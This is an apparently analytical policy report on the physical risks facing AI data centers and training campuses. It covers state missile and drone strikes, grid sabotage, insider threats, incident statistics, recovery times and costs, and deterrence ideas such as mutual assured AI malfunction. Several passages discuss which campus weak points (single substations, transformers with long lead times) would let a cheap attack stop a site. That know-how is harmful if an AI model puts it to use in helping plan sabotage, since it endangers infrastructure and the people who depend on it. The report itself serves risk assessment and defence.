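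The 2026 strikes caused immediate disruption because the sites handled payments, taxis and websites, but if a campus only trained models, most people would notice nothing on the day it stopped. That makes it a less attractive target for an attacker who wants to put pressure on a population, though not for one who wants to slow an AI project. Many campuses also run models for users, and a strike on one of those could interrupt services much as the Yandex strikes did.

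A training run is easier to back up than a cloud company's data. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is roughly 15 terabytes, and Yandex may have lost several thousand times that amount. An operator can copy a checkpoint to another continent every day, and one that does should lose at most hours or days of training progress in an attack.

Replacing the computing capacity would be much harder. Amazon's customers could move to other regions because each needed only a small share of a worldwide network. Yandex moved some of its work to rival cloud companies, but much of Russia's 4.2 gigawatts of data center capacity belongs to cryptocurrency miners and can't run government or financial services. A large training run needs far more free chips than any one cloud customer, and the chips must be close together.

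Scale also limits how far the rescue of Yandex's supercomputers applies to giant training campuses. Yandex's largest data center, at Kaluga, has a design capacity of 63 MW, according to the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, cited in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). The largest training campus has about twenty times as much IT power. The three supercomputers also worked independently, so Yandex could send them to different places. Hundreds of thousands of chips that share a network and a liquid cooling system would have to move to a comparable site, and few exist. Even at Yandex's smaller scale, replacing the damaged equipment will take about six months, by one estimate.

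### Whether an enemy could strike a campus in the United States

All the struck data centers stood within range of a state already fighting a war nearby. But the UAE and Bahrain had not been at war with Iran before it attacked them. A country can be attacked because it hosts bases or companies of the attacker's enemy, so staying out of the fighting protects it only partly.

American campuses may also be at risk. Ukraine has hit a warehouse about 1,700 kilometres inside Russia, so being deep inside a large country no longer keeps a site safe from a neighbour. Russia and China don't border the mainland United States, but both have missiles that can reach it. O'Brien, a scholar of strategy, argues in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that data centers will count as legitimate strategic targets from now on and will almost certainly be attacked in conflicts short of war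 as well. Experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* say that US data centers could be vulnerable to physical strikes and that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it lost.

Those who consider such an attack improbable accept most of this but doubt that a state would order one. Few states can strike the American mainland militarily, and any that did could expect severe retaliation, possibly nuclear. Stopping one company's training run would rarely be worth that risk. The Modern War Institute, which urges planners to prepare for attacks on giant campuses, accepts that a location inside the United States or China protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks".

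Iran's behaviour only weakly supports this argument. It threatened American companies by name and then struck their buildings in the Gulf, even while American forces were bombing Iran. Iran may have spared the American mainland because it feared further retaliation, but it may equally have lacked the means to strike the central United States, which is roughly 10,000 kilometres away. Russia and China have the means and have not attacked the mainland, which is better evidence that the threat of retaliation works. But it has worked in the absence of a direct war with the United States, and it might fail if one began or if a rival came to see a particular AI project as an intolerable danger.

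The two cases are therefore compatible, because one concerns what an enemy could do and the other what it would choose to do. Suppose there is a 1% chance per year of a war with a state that can strike the mainland, and a 5% chance that such a war would destroy a given campus. The chance of losing the campus is then 0.05% per year, and the expected loss for a $40 billion site is $20 million a year. For a campus of the same value in a region with a 10% chance of war each year and a 30% chance of destruction in each war, the expected loss is $1.2 billion a year, sixty times as much. These percentages are invented, but estimates of the American risk would have to be far too low to close a gap that large.

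An average of $20 million a year still understates the danger to the whole industry. The five largest campuses in Epoch AI's data together hold roughly an eighth of the world's AI computing capacity. All five are in the United States, so a war that reached one could reach the others.

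## Sabotage of campuses and the grid in peacetime

A state that would not risk firing a missile at an American campus might still damage one covertly. So might people with no state behind them, including the site's own staff. Sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment or supplies that aims to stop or weaken an activity. It differs from an act of war, in which a state uses armed force openly. Vandals and thieves also damage equipment deliberately, but not to stop the site's work. Protesters try to change decisions and may break the law without damaging anything, for example by blocking a gate.

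Real cases don't always fit these categories. On Christmas Day 2022, two men cut power to more than 14,000 customers near Tacoma, Washington, so that they could burgle a business. A campus on the same lines would have lost power just as it would in a terrorist attack. In the US, damaging an energy facility can carry up to 20 years in prison, whatever the motive.

### Attacks on the grid

In April 2013, attackers damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted electricity around the damage, so no customers lost power, but repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million. A decade later, the FBI had made no arrests.

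The attack in Moore County, North Carolina, on 3 December 2022 had much worse consequences. RTO Insider (2023) reports that unidentified attackers damaged two substations, cutting power to around 45,000 customers. Crews needed four days to reconnect everyone. The state's medical examiner later ruled the death of an 87-year-old woman a homicide because her oxygen equipment had stopped working in the outage. Two years after the attack, police had charged nobody.

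The number of customers who lost power depended more on the layout of the network than on the amount of damage, because San Jose had other routes for its electricity that Moore County lacked.

Berlin has had two such outages in recent months. A suspected arson attack in September 2025 left 50,000 households without power, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare* (2026). On 3 January 2026, arsonists destroyed high-voltage cables in the south-west of the city, causing its longest power cut since 1945. The cut affected around 45,000 households, or about 100,000 people, plus more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. About 24,700 households were still without power three days later, and engineers completed a temporary repair on 7 January.

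A far-left group called Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") claimed responsibility for the attack, and the authorities consider the claim authentic. In its statement, the group complained of the "insatiable" energy demands of AI and other digital technologies (Computer Weekly, *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*, 2026). It also said it was targeting "the fossil fuel economy", so AI was one grievance among several. Most of the customers who lost power were households.

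In September 2026, German police arrested a suspect in a series of attacks on power distribution systems around the country (ABC News, *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search*, 2026). Federal prosecutors have opened a terrorism investigation on suspicion of offences including sabotage and arson (DW, 2026).

### Attacks on data centers and their supporters

In the best-documented American plot against a data center, a Texas man planned to blow up an Amazon site in Ashburn, Virginia. The FBI arrested him in April 2021, just after an undercover employee gave him fake explosives that he believed were real. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year prison sentence. He had hoped to disable about 70% of the internet, but no single building carries anything close to that share of traffic.

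On 21 June 2026 an explosion damaged a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data center. *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) puts the damage at nearly $148,000. A grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man, who was burned in the explosion and called the emergency services, on five felony charges. His trial is due to start on 10 March 2027. He did not work for the utility, according to *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (Focal News, 2026). Neither account gives a motive or mentions any interruption at the data center, so it isn't clear that the data center was the target.

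Other attackers in 2026 targeted people. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a local data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his 8-year-old son were unharmed, the Associated Press reported. Four days later, prosecutors say, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. He faces federal charges. *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a Newsweek article carried by the Miami Herald, describes both attacks but mentions no arrest in the Indianapolis case. It also reports that a township treasurer in Michigan resigned over death threats linked to a 1.4-gigawatt project.

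Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies extremism at the Royal Military College of Canada, calls this a "substitution effect". He argues that as executives hire bodyguards and companies secure their offices, attackers turn to less protected targets such as local officials. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* extends the argument to the substations, power lines and contractors that a data center relies on. The prediction is reasonable, since improving the defences of one of two identical sites also shifts attacks to the other. But the attacks of April 2026 are poor evidence for it, because the attack on the local official came first. The Counter Extremism Project also cautions that two incidents don't establish a movement.

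Most opposition to data centers is lawful, and police have had trouble telling it apart from dangerous opposition. Philadelphia's police department monitored social media posts that criticised AI data centers, and wrote in a bulletin that extremists were "likely interested in targeting" the facilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes a similar warning in Virginia. These warnings reflect police concerns and are not evidence of a plot. The Soufan Center, a research group, found hundreds of threatening posts online, but these were a small fraction of the discussion.

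Protests can also include some people who plan to commit crimes. Dutch police arrested hundreds at a demonstration against a Microsoft data center and seized break-in tools and suspected stolen goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. Whoever brought the tools may have planned burglary or sabotage, but the tools aren't evidence of what the other demonstrators intended.

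### Extremists, states and insiders

Extremists usually want publicity or disorder. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, a review of fifty years of attacks on US infrastructure, cites a count of 13 white supremacists whom federal prosecutors charged with planning attacks on the energy sector between 2016 and 2022. Some white supremacist groups hope blackouts will hasten the collapse of society. In the most prominent recent case, two people received prison sentences of 20 and 18 years for plotting to destroy power equipment around Baltimore. That plot failed, as did the one in Ashburn. The American record contains many more plots by known extremists than outages they caused, but small groups can sometimes succeed, as one did in Berlin.

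A state has more money and skill, but it usually wants to weaken an opponent without provoking retaliation, so it needs to be able to deny involvement. Hiring local criminals is one way to do that. In 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine, including satellite internet equipment. A British court found that their leader had acted for Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, and jailed him for 17 years.

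Investigators may need to follow such cases across several countries. Turkish police arrested 85 people over an arson attack on a Starlink satellite station in Poland on 23 September 2026, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. Iran has no weapons that could reach U.S. energy infrastructure from its own territory, but CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* warns that Iran's supporters in the United States could carry out attacks. There is no publicly documented case of a foreign state physically sabotaging an American training campus.

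US agencies have warned that China is preparing the means to disrupt utilities in a future conflict. In February 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) adds that the group, known as Volt Typhoon, spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and water. As of December 2025, no cyberattack had cut off power to customers in North America, according to *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (Ball, 2025), testimony to Congress by the head of the electricity industry's centre for sharing security information.

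Insiders are employees, contractors and others with authorised access. They may act out of a grudge or for payment from a rival or a foreign state. Fences do little to stop them, and they may know which damage would be hardest to repair. In 2015 a US homeland security official said there were some signs that an insider had been involved at Metcalf, though nobody has proved it.

In 2007 a contractor deliberately cut the power to the data center of California's grid operator. Staff took about seven hours to restore the computers, and the state had no blackouts as a result. The contractor later pleaded guilty. The case suggests that one insider can stop a whole facility, but that the stoppage may be short if the equipment survives.

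Nobody knows how common insider sabotage is. American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders, but a breach can mean stolen data, so the ratio is weak evidence about damage to equipment. According to the same report, NERC gave insiders its highest impact score in a January 2026 assessment of threats to the high-voltage grid, based on expert judgement of how bad an attack would be. Privately owned AI data centers have no general federal duty to run background checks on the people they let in.

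### What the official counts include

The most widely quoted figure is that the US grid suffered 163 physical attacks in 2022, a record at the time and 77% more than in 2021. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* attributes it to the Department of Homeland Security and calls the 163 "direct incidents". Axios' *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (2023) gives the Energy Department's figures for the same year by type:

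80 (vandalism) + 57 (suspicious activity) + 25 (physical attack) + 1 (sabotage) = 163

The totals match, so the record number of "attacks" almost certainly includes 57 reports of suspicious activity, which an Energy Department official told Axios can mean people photographing equipment or approaching it unannounced. Without those reports, 106 incidents remain. The 77% rise implies a total of about 92 in 2021, but without the same breakdown for that year, we can't tell how much of the increase was actual damage.

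Only one incident is labeled "sabotage" in the year that included the Moore County attack and several other attacks. The labels are therefore little help in determining attackers' motives, which people filing reports soon after an incident often can't know.

Later figures have similar problems. WECC's *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025), from the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America, counts 220 incidents in 2024, up from 107 in 2023. Most of the increase came from one organisation that began reporting many more minor incidents. The total also includes theft, intrusion and suspicious activity. The number of reports has clearly risen, but these figures can't show whether serious attacks have become more common.

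Very few incidents have serious effects, such as the outage in Moore County that left tens of thousands of customers without power for several days. Ball's organisation, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, grades incidents from Level 0 to Level 3. WECC says the vast majority in 2024 were Level 1, meaning criminal activity with no impact on the grid, and much less than 1% were Level 3.

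The counts may also miss incidents. POLITICO's *Officials struggle to keep US power grid safe* found that regulators get incomplete information about attacks. Utilities must report certain serious incidents to the Energy Department, but sharing information with Ball's organisation is voluntary.

There is no official count of attacks on data centers. Operators have no general duty to report a physical attack or break-in, and American Security Project says intrusions therefore rarely become public. Some incidents fall under other rules. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) mentions state data breach laws and federal requirements, such as those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protect customers and investors. An attack that damaged a cooling unit without exposing data or causing a large financial loss might not trigger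 any of them. Some operators are also building their own substations, so attacks that a utility would have reported could be missing from the statistics.

The remaining evidence is mostly surveys and press reports. In a 2026 industry survey, more than half of data center professionals named human threats, internal or external, as their biggest security risk. But surveys measure concern, which rises with news coverage whether or not attacks increase. American Security Project writes that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at equipment outside data centers, but the passage gives no place or date.

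### What grid attacks imply for campuses

People who warn about sabotage of campuses often point to attacks on the grid. Attackers have cut power to tens of thousands of customers, and a campus depends on the same kind of equipment, so they argue that attackers could stop a campus too. Some analysts estimate that even a cheap attack could do so for months. These warnings rely on claims about how vulnerable campuses are and how often attacks happen, and the claims about vulnerability have much better support.

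A campus that draws all its power through one substation is in the same position as Moore County. A four-day outage would cost it roughly $110 million to $130 million per gigawatt, based on the AI cloud revenue used earlier, even if the repair were cheap. A campus with two full-size connections that share no equipment is more like San Jose in 2013. Rerouting power on the wider grid helps a campus only if the last few kilometres of the connection still work. Generators with enough fuel would also cover a four-day outage, but some training-site operators have chosen to do without them.

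The harm an attack does probably depends less on the attackers' skill than on whether the damaged equipment has a substitute. Sceptics say that most attacks are crude, and the Mesa explosion is an example. It injured the suspect and did $148,000 of damage, far less than the price of one large transformer. But the arsonists in Berlin cut off power to 100,000 people, and there is no public evidence that they needed a state's resources to do it.

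The largest sites are also well guarded. Bloomberg Government describes biometric checkpoints and robot guard dogs. The most critical US substations have had to meet federal security rules since the Metcalf attack. Guards protect the chips, which make up most of a campus's value, but they can't watch every kilometre of power line. An outside attacker is therefore more likely to interrupt a campus's operations than to destroy it. HSToday's *Interdependency* argues that physical attacks on utilities can still cause longer outages than cyberattacks, because someone has to replace the broken equipment.

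The frequency of such attacks is much harder to estimate. The United States has roughly 55,000 high-voltage substations. If all 106 damaging incidents of 2022 had happened at substations, the yearly rate for an average one would have been

106 ÷ 55,000 ≈ 0.0019

or once in about 520 years. Suppose that one incident in twenty cuts off the customers. An average substation would then lose its supply to an attack about once in 10,000 years, which a campus operator could ignore. But attackers choose their targets. If they were 100 times as likely to pick a campus's substation as an average one, each campus would lose power about once a century, and a country with 50 campuses would see such an outage every two years. The multiplier of 100 is invented, and there is too little data to replace it with a measured one.

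The Mesa explosion doesn't supply that data. One study mapped 2,660 data centers in America. If America's data centers draw on 1,000 different substations, then at the average rate, about two damaging incidents a year would happen at those substations even if no attacker cared about AI. One known case in 2026 is consistent with that. The trial in March may establish a motive, but a run of similar cases would be stronger evidence that attackers are choosing substations because of the data centers they supply.

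## How long a damaged campus stays down

How serious an outage is depends mostly on recovery time, the time between the loss of a site's computing capacity and its return. Public accounts of outages often measure something different, because a company that says it has recovered may mean that its website works again, even if the damaged building is still out of service.

### Service, data, capacity and training

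A service, such as email or a chatbot, recovers when people can use it again, possibly on servers far from the damaged site. Data recovers when its owner can read it again, from repaired equipment or from a copy. Computing capacity recovers when the operator has as many working chips as before. A training run recovers when it resumes from its checkpoint at a useful speed, which requires both data and computing capacity.

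After the Ukrainian strikes on Yandex in October 2026, the company's services returned in stages. The day after the third strike, Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) reported that search, maps, taxis and mail were coming back with some functions missing, while engineers were still working on payments. By 20 October, the basic functions of Yandex's mail, file storage and office programs worked again, according to the news site Lenta.ru (2026). On 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, the business daily Vedomosti (2026) reported that Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services.

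Restoring data took longer. Yandex needed until November to restore most of its cloud customers' data, and it has permanently lost nearly 3%. It has since changed its default backup settings, according to *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026). In early December, Vedomosti reported that users could again open 99.99% of the files in Yandex Disk, the company's file storage service.

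Computing capacity will probably take the longest to restore. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an industry source who told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries of replacement equipment could take up to six months. Yandex therefore probably restored its services mainly on its remaining machines.

Capacity also tends to return in stages, so a single recovery time can mislead. An analyst can instead add up the missing share of capacity over each stage:

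D = (share missing × days) + (share missing × days) + …

If a campus is completely down for 10 days and then runs at half capacity for 80 more, its owner could truthfully give the recovery time as either 10 days or 90. The loss is (1 × 10) + (0.5 × 80) = 50 days of full capacity.

### Gladstone AI's argument

The best-known estimate for an AI data center comes from Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*. Their company, Gladstone AI, works on AI and US national security. The argument has four steps:

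1. An attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 can reach a $2 billion site.
2. The attack can disable something the site needs in order to run.
3. The site would then be down for six months or more.
4. A cheap attack could therefore decide a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks.

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over twelve months, but they based their physical security estimates on fewer sources. In November 2024 they toured one data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. They later spoke to people responsible for security at AI data centers owned and run by the largest cloud companies.

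The cost range combines two estimates. One former operator thought destroying a key component would cost less than $20,000 if the attacker already had all the necessary parts. A footnote about another attack gives a budget of under $30,000. The published text doesn't show whether either figure includes scouting, training or failed attempts, but this hardly matters. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would cost $200,000 to $300,000 in materials, a tiny sum for a state. How often such an attack would work, and whether the attacker would get away with it, matter much more than the price.

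Whether the attack would stop the whole site depends on the site's design. Harris and Harris asked the data center's security lead how long the facility would need to come back online, and the lead's reply assumed that it would go offline. That reply is good evidence about one building. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, $2 billion buys about 53 MW of IT power, roughly half of one building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Similar damage would stop an entire large campus only if its buildings shared the damaged part.

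The security lead estimated the recovery time at "A year? Six months at least." Someone in that job should know the site well but may not order its equipment. Harris and Harris add that many critical components are on back-order for several years, so six months would be optimistic for a site without a spare.

The rest of the security lead's answer, its footnote, and the details of both attacks are redacted. The redactions are reasonable, since a full account would help attackers, but readers can't check which component the estimate concerns, whether the site had a spare, or whether part of the building could have kept running.

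Harris and Harris report two points that weaken their argument. One operator told them that simple, cheap additions could block the lowest-cost versions of the first attack, so a site with those additions would not be vulnerable to an attacker who had only $20,000. They also expect that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for key components. Neither point refutes the argument, because Harris and Harris found other weaknesses that remain "even in the most secure builds" and think a shorter outage could still be decisive.

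The conclusion that a cheap attack could decide a race requires only that each step be possible. To estimate how likely that outcome is, an analyst has to multiply the probabilities of the steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attempt has a 30% chance of reaching its target, a 50% chance of then stopping the whole site, a 50% chance of keeping it down for six months, and a 20% chance that such a stoppage changes who wins. The chance that the attempt decides the race is then 1.5%. Somebody who believes that the race will settle the balance of power between the United States and China might still find that alarming.

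### Three real outages

Three outages in 2026 give some idea of how long damaged sites stay down.

| | Abilene, January | Yandex, October | Amazon in the Gulf, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | No public account | About three weeks for key functions | Most customers resumed in other regions |
| Data | No reported loss | Nearly 3% of cloud customers' data lost | Data held only in Bahrain or one UAE zone lost |
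| Computing capacity | Days | Up to six months for new equipment (forecast) | More than six months, with no return date |
| Training run | No public account | No public account | None reported |

Nobody has reported that the winter weather at Abilene ruined any chips. The operator apparently had to repair or restart existing cooling equipment, which is much faster than ordering new equipment.

After a strike on one of its zones in the United Arab Emirates, Amazon's forecasts of the recovery time grew from hours to months. The fire department had cut the zone's power, and Amazon was waiting for permission to turn it back on. The company first expected to restore connectivity within "several hours", then in "at least a day", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Two days after the strike it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to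 Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). By the end of April the forecast for the UAE and Bahrain was several months, and Amazon had stopped billing customers there, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*.

On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data and resources held only in that zone or in Bahrain. An AFP story in Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), describes the sites as impossible to restart. Amazon's own statement, however, suggests that the capacity might return. The company said it was replacing the affected infrastructure and would give an update "in the coming months" (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

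At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon was telling customers to move to data centers elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* shows that Amazon had strongly recommended the same thing in the spring. By September, repairs had gone on for more than six months and Amazon still gave no completion date. It had not finished recovering data in the other two UAE zones either, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*.

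The Gulf outage supports Gladstone AI's claim that serious physical damage can stop a site for six months or more. It is much weaker evidence about the damage a $20,000 attack can do, because a state's armed forces carried out the strikes and hit Bahrain more than once. Repair crews also had to work in a region still at war. By contrast, repairs to the Metcalf substation in California took 27 days. Crews can return transformers to service within weeks if they can repair them on site, but replacing them can take years.

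None of the three outages shows how long a frontier training run takes to recover. Yandex has not said when its AI supercomputers resumed training at their new sites. The headline on Udinmwen's article describes the supercomputers as damaged, although the company had said they were not. It is also not publicly known whether the Abilene outage interrupted a run.

### Why equipment deliveries set the upper limit

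Crews can repair walls, pipes and cables while the operator waits for new machines, so the slowest item usually determines when a campus returns. If a is the time before crews can get in and assess the damage, d the delivery time of each item, i its installation time and t the final testing, the recovery time is

R = a + max(d₁ + i₁, d₂ + i₂, …) + t

Suppose crews get access after half a month. New servers take six months to arrive and one month to install, while a new main transformer takes 24 months to arrive and two months to install. Both replacements proceed at the same time, followed by one month of testing, so the campus returns to service after 0.5 + 26 + 1 = 27.5 months. Getting the servers three months sooner would not shorten the outage. If the operator already had a spare transformer, the servers would be the slowest item and the outage would last 8.5 months.

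A two-year wait for a transformer is realistic. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wrote in November 2025 that transformer delivery times had grown from less than a year to more than four, and elsewhere in the same article that they exceeded two years. It counted only two American factories that can make the large units it discussed, and described similar delays for high-voltage substation parts. Its estimates are medians from 2023 and 2024 government and industry data. Builders have ordered a lot of equipment since then, so waits in 2026 may be longer unless new factories have caught up.

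The delivery time for a new transformer is a poor forecast of how long a particular outage will last. A company that is building several campuses may have a suitable transformer on order for one of them and can send it to the damaged site instead. This delays the new campus, but may be worthwhile. The operator may also be able to repair the damaged unit, use a stored spare, or run part of the campus on the equipment that survived. If half the campus runs throughout a 24-month wait, the loss is equivalent to 12 months of full capacity.

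Replacing damaged AI chips could also slow recovery. Maxim Lagutin, a data protection consultant, told the Moskva news agency the day after the third strike that the chips might be the most expensive part of Yandex's recovery, partly because suppliers ration them between markets. He also predicted, roughly correctly, that basic services would return in one or two weeks. American companies can buy chips that Russian ones can't, but an operator replacing hundreds of thousands at once would still have to compete with other buyers. The replacements would be newer, so a rebuilt campus might do more computing with the same power.

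If an event destroys a building, recovery also depends on construction time. Epoch AI estimates that the first building at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearance to full operation. Rebuilding might be quicker because the site already has roads and a grid connection. It might also be slower because builders usually order equipment long before they need it, and the company would have had no reason to order replacements in advance.

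### What an idle campus costs

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Abilene campus at $31.2 billion. AI chips become outdated quickly, so suppose the owner writes off the whole sum evenly over five years:

$31.2 billion ÷ (5 × 365 days) ≈ $17 million a day

If the whole campus stops for three days, the owner loses the use of about $51 million of capital. A six-month stoppage costs $3.1 billion, a tenth of the price of the campus.

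By the same method, six months of downtime at Gladstone AI's $2 billion site would cost about $200 million. That is a tenth of the site's cost, but still at least 6,000 times the estimated cost of the attack. The January outage at Abilene cost about $4.3 million a day if it stopped the two buildings that Epoch AI counts as operational at the time, which together cost $7.8 billion. That is much less than the calculation for the finished campus suggests.

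The five-year assumption makes the daily figure too high, because land, buildings and utility works last longer than chips. In Epoch AI's rule of thumb, servers and networking account for $26 billion of every $38 billion. If servers and networking last five years and the rest lasts twenty, the daily figure falls from $17 million to about $13 million. New chips also lose value fastest, so an outage in the first year costs more than one in the fifth, a difference that an even write-off leaves out. Chips that survive may wear out later if they sit idle for six months, but the extra months come at the end of their lives, when they are worth least.

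The calculation leaves out repairs and the value of anything destroyed. Losing one Abilene building would mean replacing about $3.9 billion of property and going without it for a year or more. Prices may also rise when many buyers need replacements at once. The Insider reported that market participants in Russia expected servers and cloud services to become more expensive after the Yandex strikes.

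At the revenue figures used earlier, a campus the size of Abilene would lose $23 million to $27 million a day in sales as an AI cloud, or about $226 million a day if it sold access to models. Adding these amounts to the $17 million would double-count, because the revenue has to pay for the capital. The owner saves some electricity while the chips are off, but it may owe money to customers or to suppliers whose contracts continue.

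These figures exclude the value of finishing a model before a competitor. Gladstone AI's argument is about that value, which nobody can reliably price.

### What a checkpoint saves

Even with a safe checkpoint, a developer loses the computing that the campus would have done while it was down.

Suppose a training run needs a whole campus for 90 days, but the campus fails on day 60 and stays down for 180 days. A developer with a checkpoint from an hour earlier loses one hour of work. But if it waits for the campus, the run finishes on day 270, six months late.

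Now suppose the developer has a second site that can train the model at a third of the speed, and needs 10 days to move the run there. The remaining 30 days of work take 90 days at the second site, so the run finishes on day 160. That is 70 days late, but 110 days earlier than if the developer had waited.

In general, if w is the work left in full-campus days, s the relative speed of the second site, m the time needed to move and R the recovery time, moving is faster when

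m + w/s < R + w

In the example, the second site must run at more than 15% of the first site's speed for the move to save time. If the campus had failed on day one, with all 90 days of work left, the second site would need about 35%. For the three-day outage assumed in the cost calculation, moving would make no sense because the campus would be running again before the move finished.

The second site must also be large enough for its chip memory to hold at least one complete copy of the model and the data needed to train it, and have a network fast enough to keep the chips working together. If its chips are a different kind, engineers may first have to rewrite and test parts of the software, which makes m longer.

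### When a developer can absorb the loss

A developer with several campuses can take chips from experiments, smaller models or services and give them to its most important run. If the remaining sites can do the work just as efficiently, its total delay is roughly the share of capacity it lost times the recovery time:

delay ≈ share lost × R

A company that loses one of four equal campuses for six months falls about a month and a half behind, while one that loses its only campus falls six months behind. If each had a three-month lead over its closest competitor, the first would keep half its lead and the second would end up three months behind.

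The formula understates the delay if no remaining site is large enough for the main training run, which then has to wait or proceed slowly even if three-quarters of the company's chips still work. The formula also leaves out new capacity, which can make up for the loss quickly. If a company's total capacity doubled every seven months, as capacity at the largest site has, and the company lost a quarter of it, sites already under construction would restore the old total in a little over two months. The company would still have less capacity than it had planned, so a competitor that lost nothing would gain on it.

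Damage to a site can matter little to a large company's finances. Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud sales grew 39.3% from a year earlier, the fastest growth in nearly five years, in the quarter when it gave up on restoring data at several Gulf sites. But a frontier training run can't be spread across other regions as Amazon's customers were, and Justin Copie, the head of an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that computing capacity is scarcer than people realise.

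Yandex had prepared to absorb a loss, but a smaller one than it suffered. It regularly practised switching off one of its six large data centers and moving the work to the others, as Meduza explains, citing BBC News Russian. If n equal sites share the work and k of them fail, the rest can take over only if the sites were normally no busier than

(n − k) / n

To absorb one failure out of six, a company can use at most 83% of its capacity, and to absorb three, at most 50%. Few companies leave half of their expensive machines idle. After the third strike, Yandex's cloud went into emergency mode, and the company told customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors.

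Developers have more flexibility with training, because pausing a research experiment does much less harm than pausing a payment system. A company that uses half of its computing for experiments could lose half of its capacity and still finish its main training run on time, if the surviving chips were located where that run could use them. It would later lack the research that the experiments would have produced.

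Gladstone AI's claim about a race is therefore most convincing for a developer with one dominant campus, a short lead and no spare for the damaged part. A competitor would also have to be close enough to overtake it and avoid a similar loss. A developer with several comparable campuses could probably keep a smaller lead after one cheap attack, but several attacks at once could put it in Yandex's position.

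## Whether vulnerable campuses deter or invite attack

If a developer can lose its lead when a campus is out of action for six months, a rival government has a reason to attack one. Some strategists want the campus owner's government to protect the largest campuses so that an attack looks pointless. Others want it to leave them exposed to rival states, because a country has less reason to race ahead if it knows that rivals can stop its AI projects, and those rivals have less reason to panic.

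Both sides rely on deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to act by changing what it expects to happen. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterwards, even if the act succeeds. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. For a government thinking about attacking a campus, the expected gain is roughly

G = pV − c − qH

Here p is the chance that the attack stops the campus, V is what stopping it is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of the attack. q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, and H is the harm that retaliation does. Denial lowers p, while punishment raises q or H.

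Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at the research organisation RAND, adds reassurance as another approach in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A rival that doesn't fear the project gains less by stopping it, so reassurance lowers V. Mueller points out that denial works badly when attacks are cheap. If c is close to zero, as in Gladstone AI's estimate of $20,000 to $30,000 for an attack on a $2 billion site, an attack may be worth trying even with a small chance of success.

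### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known case for leaving campuses exposed comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their argument has five steps:

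1. A state would find a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence intolerable, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it.
2. The state could detect such a bid in time.
3. It could disable the project.
4. Its threat to do so is credible, and the two sides could keep the resulting conflict contained.
5. Each state expects all this and therefore holds back.

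MAIM uses the threat of attack to deter the AI project itself. This is still deterrence by denial, because the owner expects that the project would fail. The scheme works better when the campus is exposed, so protecting the campus well undermines deterrence.

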